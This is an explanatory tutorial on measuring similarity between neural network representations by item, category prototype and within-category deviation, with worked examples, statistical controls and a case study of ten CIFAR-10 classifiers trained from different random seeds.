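# Comparing neural network representations by item, category prototype and within-category deviation

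## Items, categories and the measures that compare networks

A neural network that recognises images is a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit combines the numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. When a photograph goes in, every layer produces a list of activations, one per unit, called the photograph's activation vector at that layer. The last layer turns its list into a score for each possible label, such as cat, truck or ship. A layer's representation of many photographs is the set of their activation vectors at that layer.

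Comparing two networks' representations is harder than comparing the labels they give. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of one image classifier on the same photographs in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. Each copy labelled between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly, but the copies could still represent the images differently.

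Networks can produce similar outputs from different representations, so equal accuracy does not show that two networks represent items in the same way (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods). Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give an extreme case in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They studied networks with two layers of weights that only multiply and add, and derived every setting of the weights that solves a given task as well as possible. The activations between the two layers are almost unconstrained, because the second set of weights can undo whatever the first one does. For a small task about a hierarchy of objects, they chose a perfect solution in which the objects' activation vectors form the outline of an elephant. They found this solution by calculation, and nothing in ordinary training particularly favors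 it. They also showed that networks have much less freedom when their weights must tolerate small random disturbances. Two trained networks may well have similar representations, but this has to be measured.

### Why the numbers do not line up

The activation vectors of one network form a table X, with a row for each of n photographs and a column for each of w units. A second network gives a table Y. Row 7 represents the same photograph in both tables, and likewise for every other row. The columns do not correspond in this way, because unit 12 in one network has no counterpart in the other, and the two networks may have different numbers of units.

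Subtracting one table from the other therefore doesn't show whether two representations differ. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by shuffling a network's units. The order of units is arbitrary, so the representation is the same, but the subtraction almost never gives zero.

We can avoid this problem by treating each activation vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and examining how the points lie relative to one another. This arrangement, called the representational geometry, does not depend on which unit has which activation value. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that quite different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry.

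### Items, prototypes and deviations

An item is one input (an image, a sentence, a sound) together with its activation vector. A category is a set of items that share a label, which may come from the training data or from the person doing the analysis. The prototype of a category is the average of its items' activation vectors, and the deviation of an item is whatever remains after subtracting that average. In symbols, for an item x in a category with prototype p,

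x = p + d

where d is the deviation. Suppose a layer has only two units, and three photographs of cats give (6, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 1). The cat prototype is (5, 2), and the deviations are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The deviations within a category always add up to zero. Many papers write "centroid" or "class mean" for the prototype and "residual" for the deviation.

Prototypes show which categories lie close together in a network. If the cat prototype is near the dog prototype and far from the truck prototype, the layer separates animals from vehicles. Averaging the cats into a prototype removes the differences between them. The deviations keep those differences, such as whether two tabbies are close together or whether cats on sofas lie apart from cats on grass. A comparison of whole items mixes both kinds of information, in proportions that depend on how far apart the categories are and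 how widely their members spread.

Different arrangements of items can support the same classification. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, drew several imaginary arrangements of items from two categories. In one, each category forms a cluster, and every item has its own place inside the cluster. In another, all the members of a category sit on a single point, so every deviation is zero. In a third, the categories lie along parallel lines, with each item opposite one from the other category. A straight boundary separates the categories in all of these, so a classifier that needs only such a boundary could do equally well with any of them. Two equally accurate networks could therefore share their prototypes but differ in their deviations. They could also differ in their prototypes, because the task requires only that the categories be separable, regardless of which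 ones are neighbours.

### Three ways to score agreement

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where researchers had the same trouble matching the units of a model to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The analyst first measures the distance between every pair of rows within one network and writes the results in a square table, the dissimilarity matrix. The second network gets a matrix of its own. The two matrices have the same size whatever the number of units, and their entries correspond pair by pair, so the last step is an ordinary correlation:

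RSA(X, Y) = correlation between the distances in X and the distances in Y

Each pair counts once, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances. For the 1,000 test images that Mehrer and colleagues used, that is 499,500.

The analyst makes two choices in RSA. The distance may be Euclidean (the straight-line distance between two points) or, very commonly, the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors across units. The final correlation may use the distances themselves (Pearson) or only their ranks (Spearman). Mehrer and colleagues square the Pearson correlation and call the result representational consistency. Squaring makes the figures look lower. For example, a correlation of 0.7 becomes a consistency of 0.49.

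Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, replaces distances with inner products. The inner product of two items is the sum, over all units, of one item's activation times the other's, and it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The analyst first subtracts from each column its mean over all rows, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

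Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two networks' tables of inner products. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. It tested the measure on ten networks of identical design, trained from different random starts, by checking how often the most similar layer in another network was the layer at the same depth. This happened 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with any version of canonical correlation analysis, an older technique.

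CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the items vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions in the layer just before the output, and the data had ten categories. This is consistent with the prototypes contributing much of a high CKA score in a late layer, but does not prove it.

Procrustes alignment keeps the points themselves. It turns one cloud, and flips it if that helps, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then reports the gap that remains:

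d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. No trial and error is necessary, since the best Q has an exact solution. The result is a distance, so zero means a perfect match and larger numbers mean less agreement. If one network has more units than the other, Williams and colleagues suggest padding the narrower table with zeros, or reducing both to a common number of dimensions. They favour measures of this family because these obey the triangle inequality: two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The usual forms of RSA and CKA carry no such guarantee, which matters to anyone who wants to sort many networks into groups.

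Each of these measures is designed to ignore some differences. The table shows the effect on the score of rotating one network's points, multiplying all its activations by the same number, or adding the same vector to every point.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Overall scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| RSA with correlation distance | can change the score | no effect | can change the score |
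| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Procrustes, after centring | no effect | changes the score | no effect |
| Procrustes, after centring and dividing each table by its size | no effect | no effect | no effect |

The second row shows a practical problem, because the correlation distance is widely used. Mehrer and colleagues found that subtracting the average activation pattern from each image's pattern raised the agreement between their networks somewhat, so a small part of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of distance.

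Stretching the space in only one direction generally changes every score in the table. Kornblith and colleagues argue against using a measure that ignores all such changes, even though the next layer of a network can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. They point out that such a measure can give the same score to every representation once a layer has at least as many units as there are items, which makes it useless for wide layers. They add that training itself is sensitive to stretching and that the large directions are similar from one trained network to the next, so ignoring stretches would lose real information.

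*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that the measures are not interchangeable and can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike.

### What a row stands for

The formulas above all take a table as input, and they work whether each row represents a single photograph or the average of a hundred photographs with the same label. With 1,000 images in ten categories, RSA compares 499,500 distances if the rows are items and 45 if they are category prototypes.

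Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that researchers choose and group the inputs before applying any measure, so no property of the measure can correct a poor choice. Practice differs between fields, with machine-learning papers mostly using one row per input and neuroscientists averaging over repeated presentations of the same stimulus. In Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel data, changing which categories they compared changed the result by more than the effect they were trying to measure.

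An analyst can compare deviations in two ways. The first is to subtract each category's prototype from its items and apply any of the measures to the resulting deviations. The second is to keep the item table and use only the distances between members of the same category. With Euclidean distance, the prototype cancels in the second method, since (p + d₁) − (p + d₂) = d₁ − d₂. Mehrer and colleagues used the second method, which kept 49,500 of their 499,500 distances.

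Averaging also leaves far fewer rows, which can distort a score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures such as CKA give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and that this baseline rises with the number of units relative to the number of rows. For purely random activations with w units and n rows, linear CKA is roughly w/(w + n). With 192 units, that is about 0.16 for 1,000 rows and about 0.95 for ten. Real activations are less spread out than random ones, so the true baseline is probably lower, but a CKA of 0.9 between two sets of ten prototypes is weak evidence by itself that they are similar. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the rows of one table many times, so that they no longer match the other's, and checking how far the real score exceeds the shuffled scores.

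### What an average can hide

A prototype need not resemble any member of its category. Suppose half of the flamingo photographs lie near (0, 8) in a layer with two units, because they are close-ups, and the other half lie near (8, 0), because the birds are far away. The prototype is (4, 4), but none of the photographs lie near that point. A second network might place every flamingo photograph near (4, 4) and have the same prototype, so the two networks would differ only in their within-category deviations.

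*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), a paper on explaining image classifiers' decisions, gives flamingos as an example of a class that splits into groups by viewpoint and distance, and therefore fits several centres to each class. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of methods in medical imaging, calls the single prototype a bottleneck for classes that vary widely or have several distinct forms.

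*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) represents each class with a single prototype, the average of 16 images. It argues that a few odd images barely move this average and reports that its results hardly improved beyond four images. It also acknowledges that one average represents a class poorly when the class contains several visual sub-groups. So when two networks have similar prototypes, it is worth checking whether their categories form single clusters before concluding that they represent the categories alike.

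The word "prototype" has an older meaning in psychology. In the theory that Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, people organise a concept around its clearest cases. *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019) summarises the theory as claiming that some members represent a category better than others, that categories have blurred edges, and that no fixed list of necessary and sufficient features defines them. A robin, for example, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate how typical each member is. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) builds something closer to this kind of prototype from activations by averaging only the typical members. In x = p + d, the prototype p is the mean of all the items with a given label, so a penguin counts as much as a robin.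 One can calculate it for any set of items, including a set that nobody would recognise as a concept.

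## Splitting distances into prototype and deviation parts

The equation x = p + d splits an item into its prototype and its deviation. RSA compares distances between pairs of items, so we need a similar split for distances, and squared Euclidean distance has one.

Take an item x = p + d from one category and an item y = q + e from another, where p and q are the prototypes and d and e are the deviations. The items differ by (p − q) + (d − e), and the squared length of that difference is

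‖x − y‖² = ‖p − q‖² + ‖d − e‖² + 2 (p − q)·(d − e)

where the dot is an inner product. The right-hand side contains the squared distance between the prototypes, the squared distance between the deviations, and a cross term. The cross term is negative when the items lean towards each other's category and positive when they lean away. Suppose two prototypes lie 4 apart on a line. An item that deviates by 1 towards the other prototype is 3 away from it, and 9 = 16 + 1 − 8. An item that deviates by 1 in the opposite direction is 5 away, and 25 = 16 + 1 + 8. If both items belong to the same category, then p = q and only the deviation distance remains.

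The cross term disappears when we average over all pairs that take one item from each category. In the example, 9 and 25 average to 17, which is 16 + 1. This happens because the deviations within a category add up to zero. The difference d − e therefore averages to zero, and so does its inner product with the fixed vector p − q. The deviation distance also becomes simpler, since ‖d − e‖² = ‖d‖² + ‖e‖² − 2 d·e, and d·e averages to zero as well. Let s be the spread of a category, meaning the average squared length of its deviations. Then

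average of ‖x − y‖² between A and B = ‖p − q‖² + s(A) + s(B)

Two categories can therefore be far apart on average because their prototypes are far apart, because their members spread widely, or both. RSA correlates the individual distances, not their averages, so the cross term still affects its score. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) also links the cross term to the errors that trained models make.

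### The same split for total scatter

The scatter of a set of points is the sum of their squared distances from their mean. If m is the mean of all items (the grand mean), and category c has n(c) items and prototype p(c), then

Σ ‖x − m‖² = Σ n(c) ‖p(c) − m‖² + Σ ‖d‖²

The left-hand side is the total scatter. The first sum on the right, over categories, is the between-category scatter, and the last sum, over items, is the within-category scatter. The cross terms cancel for the same reason as before. O'Neill (2021), in *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix*, derives this kind of split for groups of any size.

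Researchers often reduce the split to one number per network. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) defines class separation as 1 minus the ratio of within-category to total scatter. It is 0 when all the prototypes are identical and 1 when every item coincides with its category's prototype. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, divide between-category scatter by within-category scatter. They gave 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, to the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The ratio was 0.0278 at the model's input and peaked at 0.0862 in layer 13 of 28.

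Even where this ratio is highest, prototypes account for only about 8% of the total scatter, if both quantities are sums over items. The model still distinguishes the emotions much better than chance. A linear classifier using the layer 11 activations named the right emotion for 63.6% of new texts, compared with 10% by chance and 54.6% for a classifier using only word frequencies. The vectors have 3,072 dimensions, and most of the within-category scatter probably lies in directions that do little to distinguish the emotions.

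### Two networks with the same prototypes

The following example has three categories of two items each, and a layer with three units. In both networks the prototypes are

A = (0, 0, 0), B = (4, 0, 0), C = (0, 3, 0)

In each category, one item lies above the prototype and the other below it along the third axis. In network one they deviate by 1 in category A, 2 in B and 3 in C. In network two they deviate by 3 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C. The upper item in each category is the same in both networks. Every deviation is perpendicular to the plane of the prototypes, so the cross term is zero for every pair.

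There are 15 pairs of items, with these squared distances:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Network one | Network two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items of A | 1 | 4 | 36 |
| Both items of B | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Both items of C | 1 | 36 | 4 |
| A and B, both upper or both lower | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| A and B, one upper and one lower | 2 | 25 | 41 |
| A and C, both upper or both lower | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| A and C, one upper and one lower | 2 | 25 | 25 |
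| B and C, both upper or both lower | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| B and C, one upper and one lower | 2 | 50 | 34 |

The averages follow the formula. In network one the four distances between A and B average 21, which is 16 + 1 + 4. In network two they average 29, which is 16 + 9 + 4.

The squared distances between prototypes are 16, 9 and 25 in both networks, so their correlation is 1. The within-category distances are 4, 16 and 36 in network one and 36, 16 and 4 in network two, so their correlation is about −0.96. Over all 15 pairs the correlation is about 0.24. An analyst could therefore report perfect agreement, near-perfect disagreement or weak agreement between the same two networks, depending on which distances they compare.

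Both networks have a between-category scatter of 33.3 and a within-category scatter of 28, which gives a class separation of 0.54. Networks with the same class separation can still differ in which categories are tight and which are loose.

Squaring the correlations, as Mehrer and colleagues do for representational consistency, gives 1 for the prototypes, 0.92 for the within-category distances and 0.06 for the items. The within-category correlation is negative, because the categories that are tight in one network are loose in the other, but squaring it makes it look like strong agreement. Two trained copies of the same network probably won't show such a strong negative correlation, but it is safer to report the signed correlation before squaring it.

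The correlation of −0.96 reflects only which categories spread widely, because each category has just two items. With more items, a correlation pooled over all within-category distances also depends on which members of a category lie close together. If trucks varied more than frogs in both networks, but each network placed different trucks close together, the pooled correlation would still be positive. To isolate the arrangement inside categories, an analyst can compute the correlation separately for each category and then average the results.

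### Two kinds of deviation analysis

Within-category distances don't capture how the deviations of different categories relate to each other. Suppose the upper item in each category is a photograph taken in bright light and the lower item one taken in dim light. In network one, brighter light then moves the photograph in the same direction in every category. If we swap the two items of C in a copy of network one, the bright photograph of C lies below its prototype. The two photographs of C are still 6 apart, so no within-category distance has changed, but brighter light now moves the photograph in the opposite direction in C from A and B.

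Detecting this requires the full geometry of the deviation vectors, including the distances between deviations from different categories. This analysis also tests whether categories vary in the same directions.

| Squared distances compared | Number | Network one and network two | Network one and its copy with C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between prototypes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between items of the same category | 3 | −0.96 | 1 |
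| Between all deviation vectors | 15 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Between all items | 15 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

In the last column, agreement between prototypes and agreement within categories are both perfect, yet the correlation over all items is only 0.38. Agreement between items is therefore not simply a blend of the other two. The disagreement comes entirely from pairs of items in different categories, where the deviation distance depends on whether the two items deviate in the same direction. Such pairs are usually the majority, and they make up about 90% of all pairs in Mehrer and colleagues' test set.

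A swap is a special case of rotating one category's deviations around its prototype. Any such rotation preserves the distances within the category, and Avidan and colleagues use rotations of this kind as an experimental tool. Within-category distances are enough to test whether two networks represent the same cats as similar, but deviation vectors are needed to test whether the networks have a common direction for brightness, pose or size across many categories.

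CKA can also be applied to each category separately or to the pooled deviations of all categories. Within a single category, CKA automatically subtracts the category's mean, so it compares only deviations, and rotating each category's deviations separately doesn't change the result. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies CKA to networks with different random seeds, within single classes and over all classes, with 2,500 images per class. CKA on the pooled deviations is sensitive to shared directions. Between network one and its swapped copy, CKA is 1 within each category but only 0.08 on the pooled deviations.

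### The comparison step by step

1. Choose the items and the categories. Both networks need the same items with the same labels, and preferably equally many items per category. The labels determine what counts as a deviation. If "cat" and "dog" become a single category, "animal", the difference between the cat and dog prototypes moves into the deviations, while the total scatter stays the same. Demircan and colleagues, for example, measured class separation once for 1,854 kinds of object and once for 26 broad categories.

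2. Subtract the grand mean from every item, separately in each network. This matters only for measures that a shift can change, such as cosines and correlation distances.

3. Calculate the prototypes and the deviations. If the analysis also measures how far an item is from its own prototype, leave that item out of the prototype's average. Otherwise the item pulls the prototype towards itself, and with n items the distance comes out too short by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With five items, that is 20%.

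4. Form three matrices for each network, containing the distances between items, between prototypes and between deviations. For the within-category analysis, keep only the entries of the item matrix that join members of the same category.

5. Compare the corresponding matrices of the two networks, using the same measure at every level. A Pearson correlation for the items and a rank correlation for the prototypes would add a difference that has nothing to do with the networks.

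6. Run the controls. Repeat the prototype comparison with randomly formed groups, shuffle the rows of one table to find the score of unrelated representations, and check how reliable each matrix is.

The choice of distance in step 4 matters because the identities above hold for squared Euclidean distances but not for unsquared ones. Correlating unsquared distances is still a legitimate comparison. Correlation distance is a more serious problem because it depends on the angle between two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean across units. If a category's prototype is long, its members all point in nearly the same direction and have small correlation distances, even when their deviations are large. Mehrer and colleagues mainly used this distance, so their within-category distances still depend partly on the prototypes.

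An analyst can split correlation distances exactly as above by standardising every item's vector before computing the prototypes. Standardising a vector means subtracting its mean across units and dividing by its standard deviation. The split works because the correlation distance is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between standardised vectors, a fact that Caplette and Lippé (2026) use in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*.

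### What centring does to cosines

The ten emotion prototypes in Bollepally and colleagues' study show why step 2 is sometimes necessary. Each prototype was the average of 400 vectors, and the cosine between prototypes exceeded 0.99 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so the prototypes for "furious" and "grateful" pointed in almost the same direction. This was because all descriptions of situations shared a large component, whatever the emotion. Bollepally and colleagues therefore subtracted the grand mean and used the remaining vectors as the emotion directions.

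The effect appears with just two prototypes, (100, 1) and (100, −1), whose cosine is 0.9998. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Centring any two different prototypes on their mean removes their common component, but it also makes them exact opposites.

More generally, subtracting the mean of n vectors from each of them makes them negatively correlated. O'Neill describes the centring matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. If the original vectors are independent and equally variable, these entries are proportional to the variances and covariances after centring. The correlation between any two centred vectors is then

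(−1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = −1/(n − 1)

This is −1 for two categories, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. A cosine of −0.1 between two of ten centred emotion prototypes therefore wouldn't suggest that the emotions are opposites, because unrelated prototypes would give about the same value.

Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, argue against centring brain data for this sort of reason. They simulated the responses of 100 voxels (the small cubes that a brain scan divides the tissue into) to faces and houses, in two halves of an experiment. The correlation between the halves was 0.7 for faces with faces and 0.3 for every other pairing, including houses with houses. After centring, faces and houses had the same positive correlation between the halves, so it was no longer possible to tell that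 only faces had a reliable response of their own. Garrido and colleagues add that centring can change which pairs of conditions are most alike. They recommend working with the original data in most cases, except when the covariance between all conditions is extremely high.

The emotion prototypes seem to be such an exception, since their raw cosines contain almost no usable information. But centred cosines depend on the set of categories, so adding an eleventh emotion would change all of them. Euclidean distances avoid this problem because centring doesn't change them. If the categories differ in size, the analyst also has to decide whether m is the mean of all items, which favours the large categories, or the mean of the prototypes, which weights every category equally.

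Subtracting prototypes from items has the same side effect within each category. The resulting correlation between deviations is only about −0.01 with 100 items per category, but it is −1 with two, which is why the two items of each category in the worked example lie exactly opposite each other. For independent items with equal variance and n items per category, squared distances between deviations are on average n/(n − 1) times as large within a category as between categories, or twice as large when n = 2. This pattern appears in both networks and can raise the correlation between their full deviation matrices even if the networks have nothing in common. Shuffling the items within each category of one network shows how much agreement the pattern produces by itself.

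Subtracting a separately measured baseline can cause the opposite error. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, simulated an experiment with a control condition that evoked only the response common to all stimuli. The measured control pattern was noisy, so subtracting it added the same random fluctuation to every stimulus pattern and made the patterns look more alike than they were.

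### Estimated prototypes lie too far apart

If the 100 photographs of cats are a sample from a much larger set, their average misses the true cat prototype by a small random amount. Such errors increase the squared distance between two estimated prototypes on average:

expected squared distance = true squared distance + v(A)/n(A) + v(B)/n(B)

Here n is the number of items and v is the average squared distance of a category's items from its true prototype. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that the bias arises in brain recordings because the noise is squared in the formula. Squared noise cannot cancel, so the estimated distance is positive even when the true distance is zero.

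A bias that is equal for all pairs leaves a Pearson correlation of squared distances unchanged, but a bias that varies between pairs distorts it, as *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) points out. Suppose that v is 100 in every category and all true squared distances are 5. Two categories with 100 items each will appear to be 7 apart on average, while a category with only 10 items will appear to be 16 from each of them. The small category looks like an outlier in both networks, which makes their prototype matrices agree. A category with a wide spread has the same effect. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the same warning for experiments that measure some conditions more noisily than others.

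The average-distance formula suggests a correction. The average squared distance between two categories contains both spreads, and the distances within each category give an estimate of its spread. So

unbiased squared distance = average between A and B − ½ (average within A) − ½ (average within B)

where the averages within a category leave out the zero distance from an item to itself. In network one of the worked example, this gives 21 − 2 − 8 = 11 for A and B, compared with 16 between the estimated prototypes. For A and C it gives 19 − 2 − 18 = −1. An unbiased estimate has to fall below the true value about as often as above it, so it can be negative when the true distance is small or the sample is tiny.

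Neuroscientists usually obtain an unbiased distance by splitting the data into two independent halves, computing the difference between the two prototypes in each half, and taking the inner product of the two differences. The errors in the halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average. Caplette and Lippé prove that this inner product is also a between-category distance minus a within-category distance, both measured across the halves. They then add the between-category distances within each half, which makes the estimate less variable. On recordings of the brain's magnetic field, their version gave slightly more consistent results across sessions than the usual one, and in simulations it was closer to the truth. Their version requires a random split, and neither method fully removes the bias from correlation distances.

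The correction matters only when the items stand for a larger category. If the analyst wants to know how two networks represent these particular 100 photographs, the average of their representations is the prototype by definition, so there is no sampling error. An analyst making claims about cats in general needs the correction, or at least enough items to make v/n small compared with the distances between prototypes.

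Unequal category sizes also affect the within-category comparison. A category with 100 items contributes 4,950 pairs and one with 20 items contributes 190, so a pooled correlation mostly describes the large category. Drawing the same number of items from every category, and repeating the draw several times, solves this problem and makes the bias in the prototype distances more even across categories.

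### Few pairs, much averaging and the random-grouping control

Prototype comparisons often give higher scores than item comparisons, and some of the difference can arise without any special role for the categories.

One reason is the small number of pairs. Three categories give only three distances, and two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. Ten categories give 45 distances, but these are not independent, because each prototype is used in nine of them and an unusual prototype shifts all nine.

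Averaging also removes noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues give a formula for the correlation between two average patterns. If each true pattern has a variance of 1, the noise has variance v and each average covers n measurements, then

expected correlation = true correlation / (1 + v/n)

For a true correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 10, the expected correlation is 0.27 with 5 measurements and 0.73 with 100. Averaging the items of a category similarly reduces anything that varies from item to item, including real differences between the items. Two networks can therefore match better on averages than on items simply because averaging reduces the variation on which they differ.

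The random-grouping control tests this explanation. The analyst randomly assigns the items to groups that match the real categories in number and size, using the same assignment for both networks. The analyst then replaces the prototypes with the averages of these groups and repeats the comparison many times. The matrices stay the same size and each average covers the same number of items, but the groups no longer correspond to categories. If the networks agree as well on random groups as on real categories, averaging is enough to explain the high score.

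In the worked example, one regrouping pairs the upper items of A and B, the lower item of A with the upper item of C, and the two remaining items. The correlation between the networks' prototype distances then falls from 1 to −0.37. A single regrouping with three distances is not evidence, so the control needs many repetitions. In Mehrer and colleagues' image classifiers, prototype distances agreed better between networks for the real categories than for random groups.

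A positive result shows that the grouping matters, but other groupings that put similar items together might do just as well. For example, grouping photographs by background colour could also beat random groups if both networks represent colour. The analyst would have to compare the category labels with such alternatives to show that the labels themselves matter. Random groups also have averages close to the grand mean, so the distances between them are small and vary little. Part of the advantage of real categories may come from the wider range of their distances.

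### Reliability at each level

A low score can also mean that one of the matrices is unreliable. Researchers usually check this by splitting the data in half, building a matrix from each half and correlating the two. Half the data gives a noisier matrix than all of it, so they adjust the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.8 to 0.89. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* does this for dissimilarity matrices from brain scans, using odd-numbered repetitions of each stimulus for one half and even-numbered repetitions for the other.

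Ordinary trained networks always give the same activations for the same input, so if the distances between items differ across two such networks, measurement noise is not the cause. For the same reason, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* sets the reliability of network responses to 1 and estimates reliability only for the brain data, in which each image appeared three times.

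A network's prototypes can also be unreliable because they depend on which items were sampled. Different photographs of cats, for example, would have given a different average. To measure this, the analyst randomly splits the items of each category into two halves, computes a prototype matrix from each half and correlates the two matrices. This doesn't work for distances between items or between deviations, because the halves contain different items, so their matrices have no matching entries. These levels require repeated measurements of the same items.

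Comparisons with brain data need a separate reliability for each level because averaging over a category removes much of the measurement noise. The correlation between two matrices cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the brain's item matrix has a reliability of 0.25 and its prototype matrix 0.81, while both network matrices have a reliability of 1. The ceilings are then 0.5 for items and 0.9 for prototypes. Observed correlations of 0.40 for items and 0.72 for prototypes would both be 80% of their ceilings, so the higher prototype correlation would not be evidence of better agreement about prototypes.

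## Ten image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

Mehrer and colleagues compared network representations by item, category prototype and within-category distance to find out why separately trained copies of a network represent the same images differently. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and in their experiment it affected only the networks' starting weights.

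The network, All-CNN-C, has nine convolutional layers. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They then compared the copies layer by layer on 1,000 test photographs, 100 per category. Each consistency score is an average over the 45 possible pairs of networks.

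The ten networks had almost the same geometry in the first layer. Agreement fell with depth, and the representational consistency of items was only 0.44 in the last layer. A later layer resembled other layers of its own network more than it resembled the same layer of another network. In a second design, All-CNN-7, consistency fell only to 0.71.

For comparison, Mehrer and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed the training images. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same categories but no photographs in common, and trained networks on each half. Consistency dropped about as much as it did when only the starting weights changed.

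### Prototypes agree better than items

The copies could have disagreed because they arranged the ten categories differently, or because they arranged the photographs differently inside each category. The training task rules out neither. The final layer gave these results:

| Distance | Consistency of items | Consistency of prototypes | Items, as a correlation | Prototypes, as a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
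| Correlation distance | 0.44 | 0.88 | about 0.67 | about 0.94 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.74 | 0.95 | about 0.86 | about 0.98 |

Prototype consistency stayed comparably high in all nine layers. The consistency of within-category distances fell with depth about as steeply as item consistency did. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that the networks arrange the categories similarly and differ mostly in how they place individual photographs.

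The last two columns undo the squaring, which makes the gap look smaller, especially with Euclidean distance, where items correlate at 0.86 and prototypes at 0.98. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance gives high scores partly because it depends on how strongly a photograph activates the layer overall, which can hide differences in the pattern of activation. Euclidean consistency was lower when they first scaled all activation vectors to the same length. Agreement fell with depth under every distance they tried, but the choice of distance affects whether the final disagreement counts as large or moderate.

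The within-category result may overstate how well the networks agree on individual photographs. Mehrer and colleagues pooled the distances from all ten categories, so the score also rises when the networks agree on which categories vary most.

### What the random groups rule out

Mehrer and colleagues used the random-grouping control to test whether averaging and the small matrix of 45 distances could explain the prototype result. The consistency of the random groups had a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.81. The real categories had a consistency of 0.88, so these two factors are not enough to explain the result.

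The interval is wide, though. With 45 distances, a meaningless grouping can give a consistency of 0.81, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9. Without the control, that would look like strong agreement.

The random groups also contain some category information. A random group of 100 photographs rarely has exactly ten from each category, and a group with 15 trucks has an average slightly nearer to the truck prototype in every copy. Since the prototypes agree across copies, this raises the random groups' agreement too and makes the control stricter than it looks. Putting exactly ten photographs from each category in every group would remove this effect and show what averaging does by itself.

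### Clustering and dropout

Mehrer and colleagues also measured how tightly each category clusters. Their category clustering index is

CCI = (across − within) / (across + within)

where "across" is the average distance between items of different categories and "within" is the average distance between items of the same category. If these are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5. It is 0 when the categories do not cluster at all and 1 when every item coincides with its prototype.

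Across the layers of All-CNN-C, the index and the consistency of items had a correlation of −0.92, so layers that separated the categories better tended to be less consistent between copies. This does not show that clustering causes the disagreement, because there are only nine layers and anything else that changes steadily with depth would give a similar correlation.

An experiment with dropout is more informative, because it changed the clustering while the layer stayed the same. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network tends to rely less on any one of them. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates, from 0 to 0.8. Clustering increased with the dropout rate. The consistency of items in the final layer also rose, from 0.44 without dropout to 0.65 at a rate of 0.6. It reached 0.68 when they also applied dropout during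 testing and averaged ten distance matrices per network.

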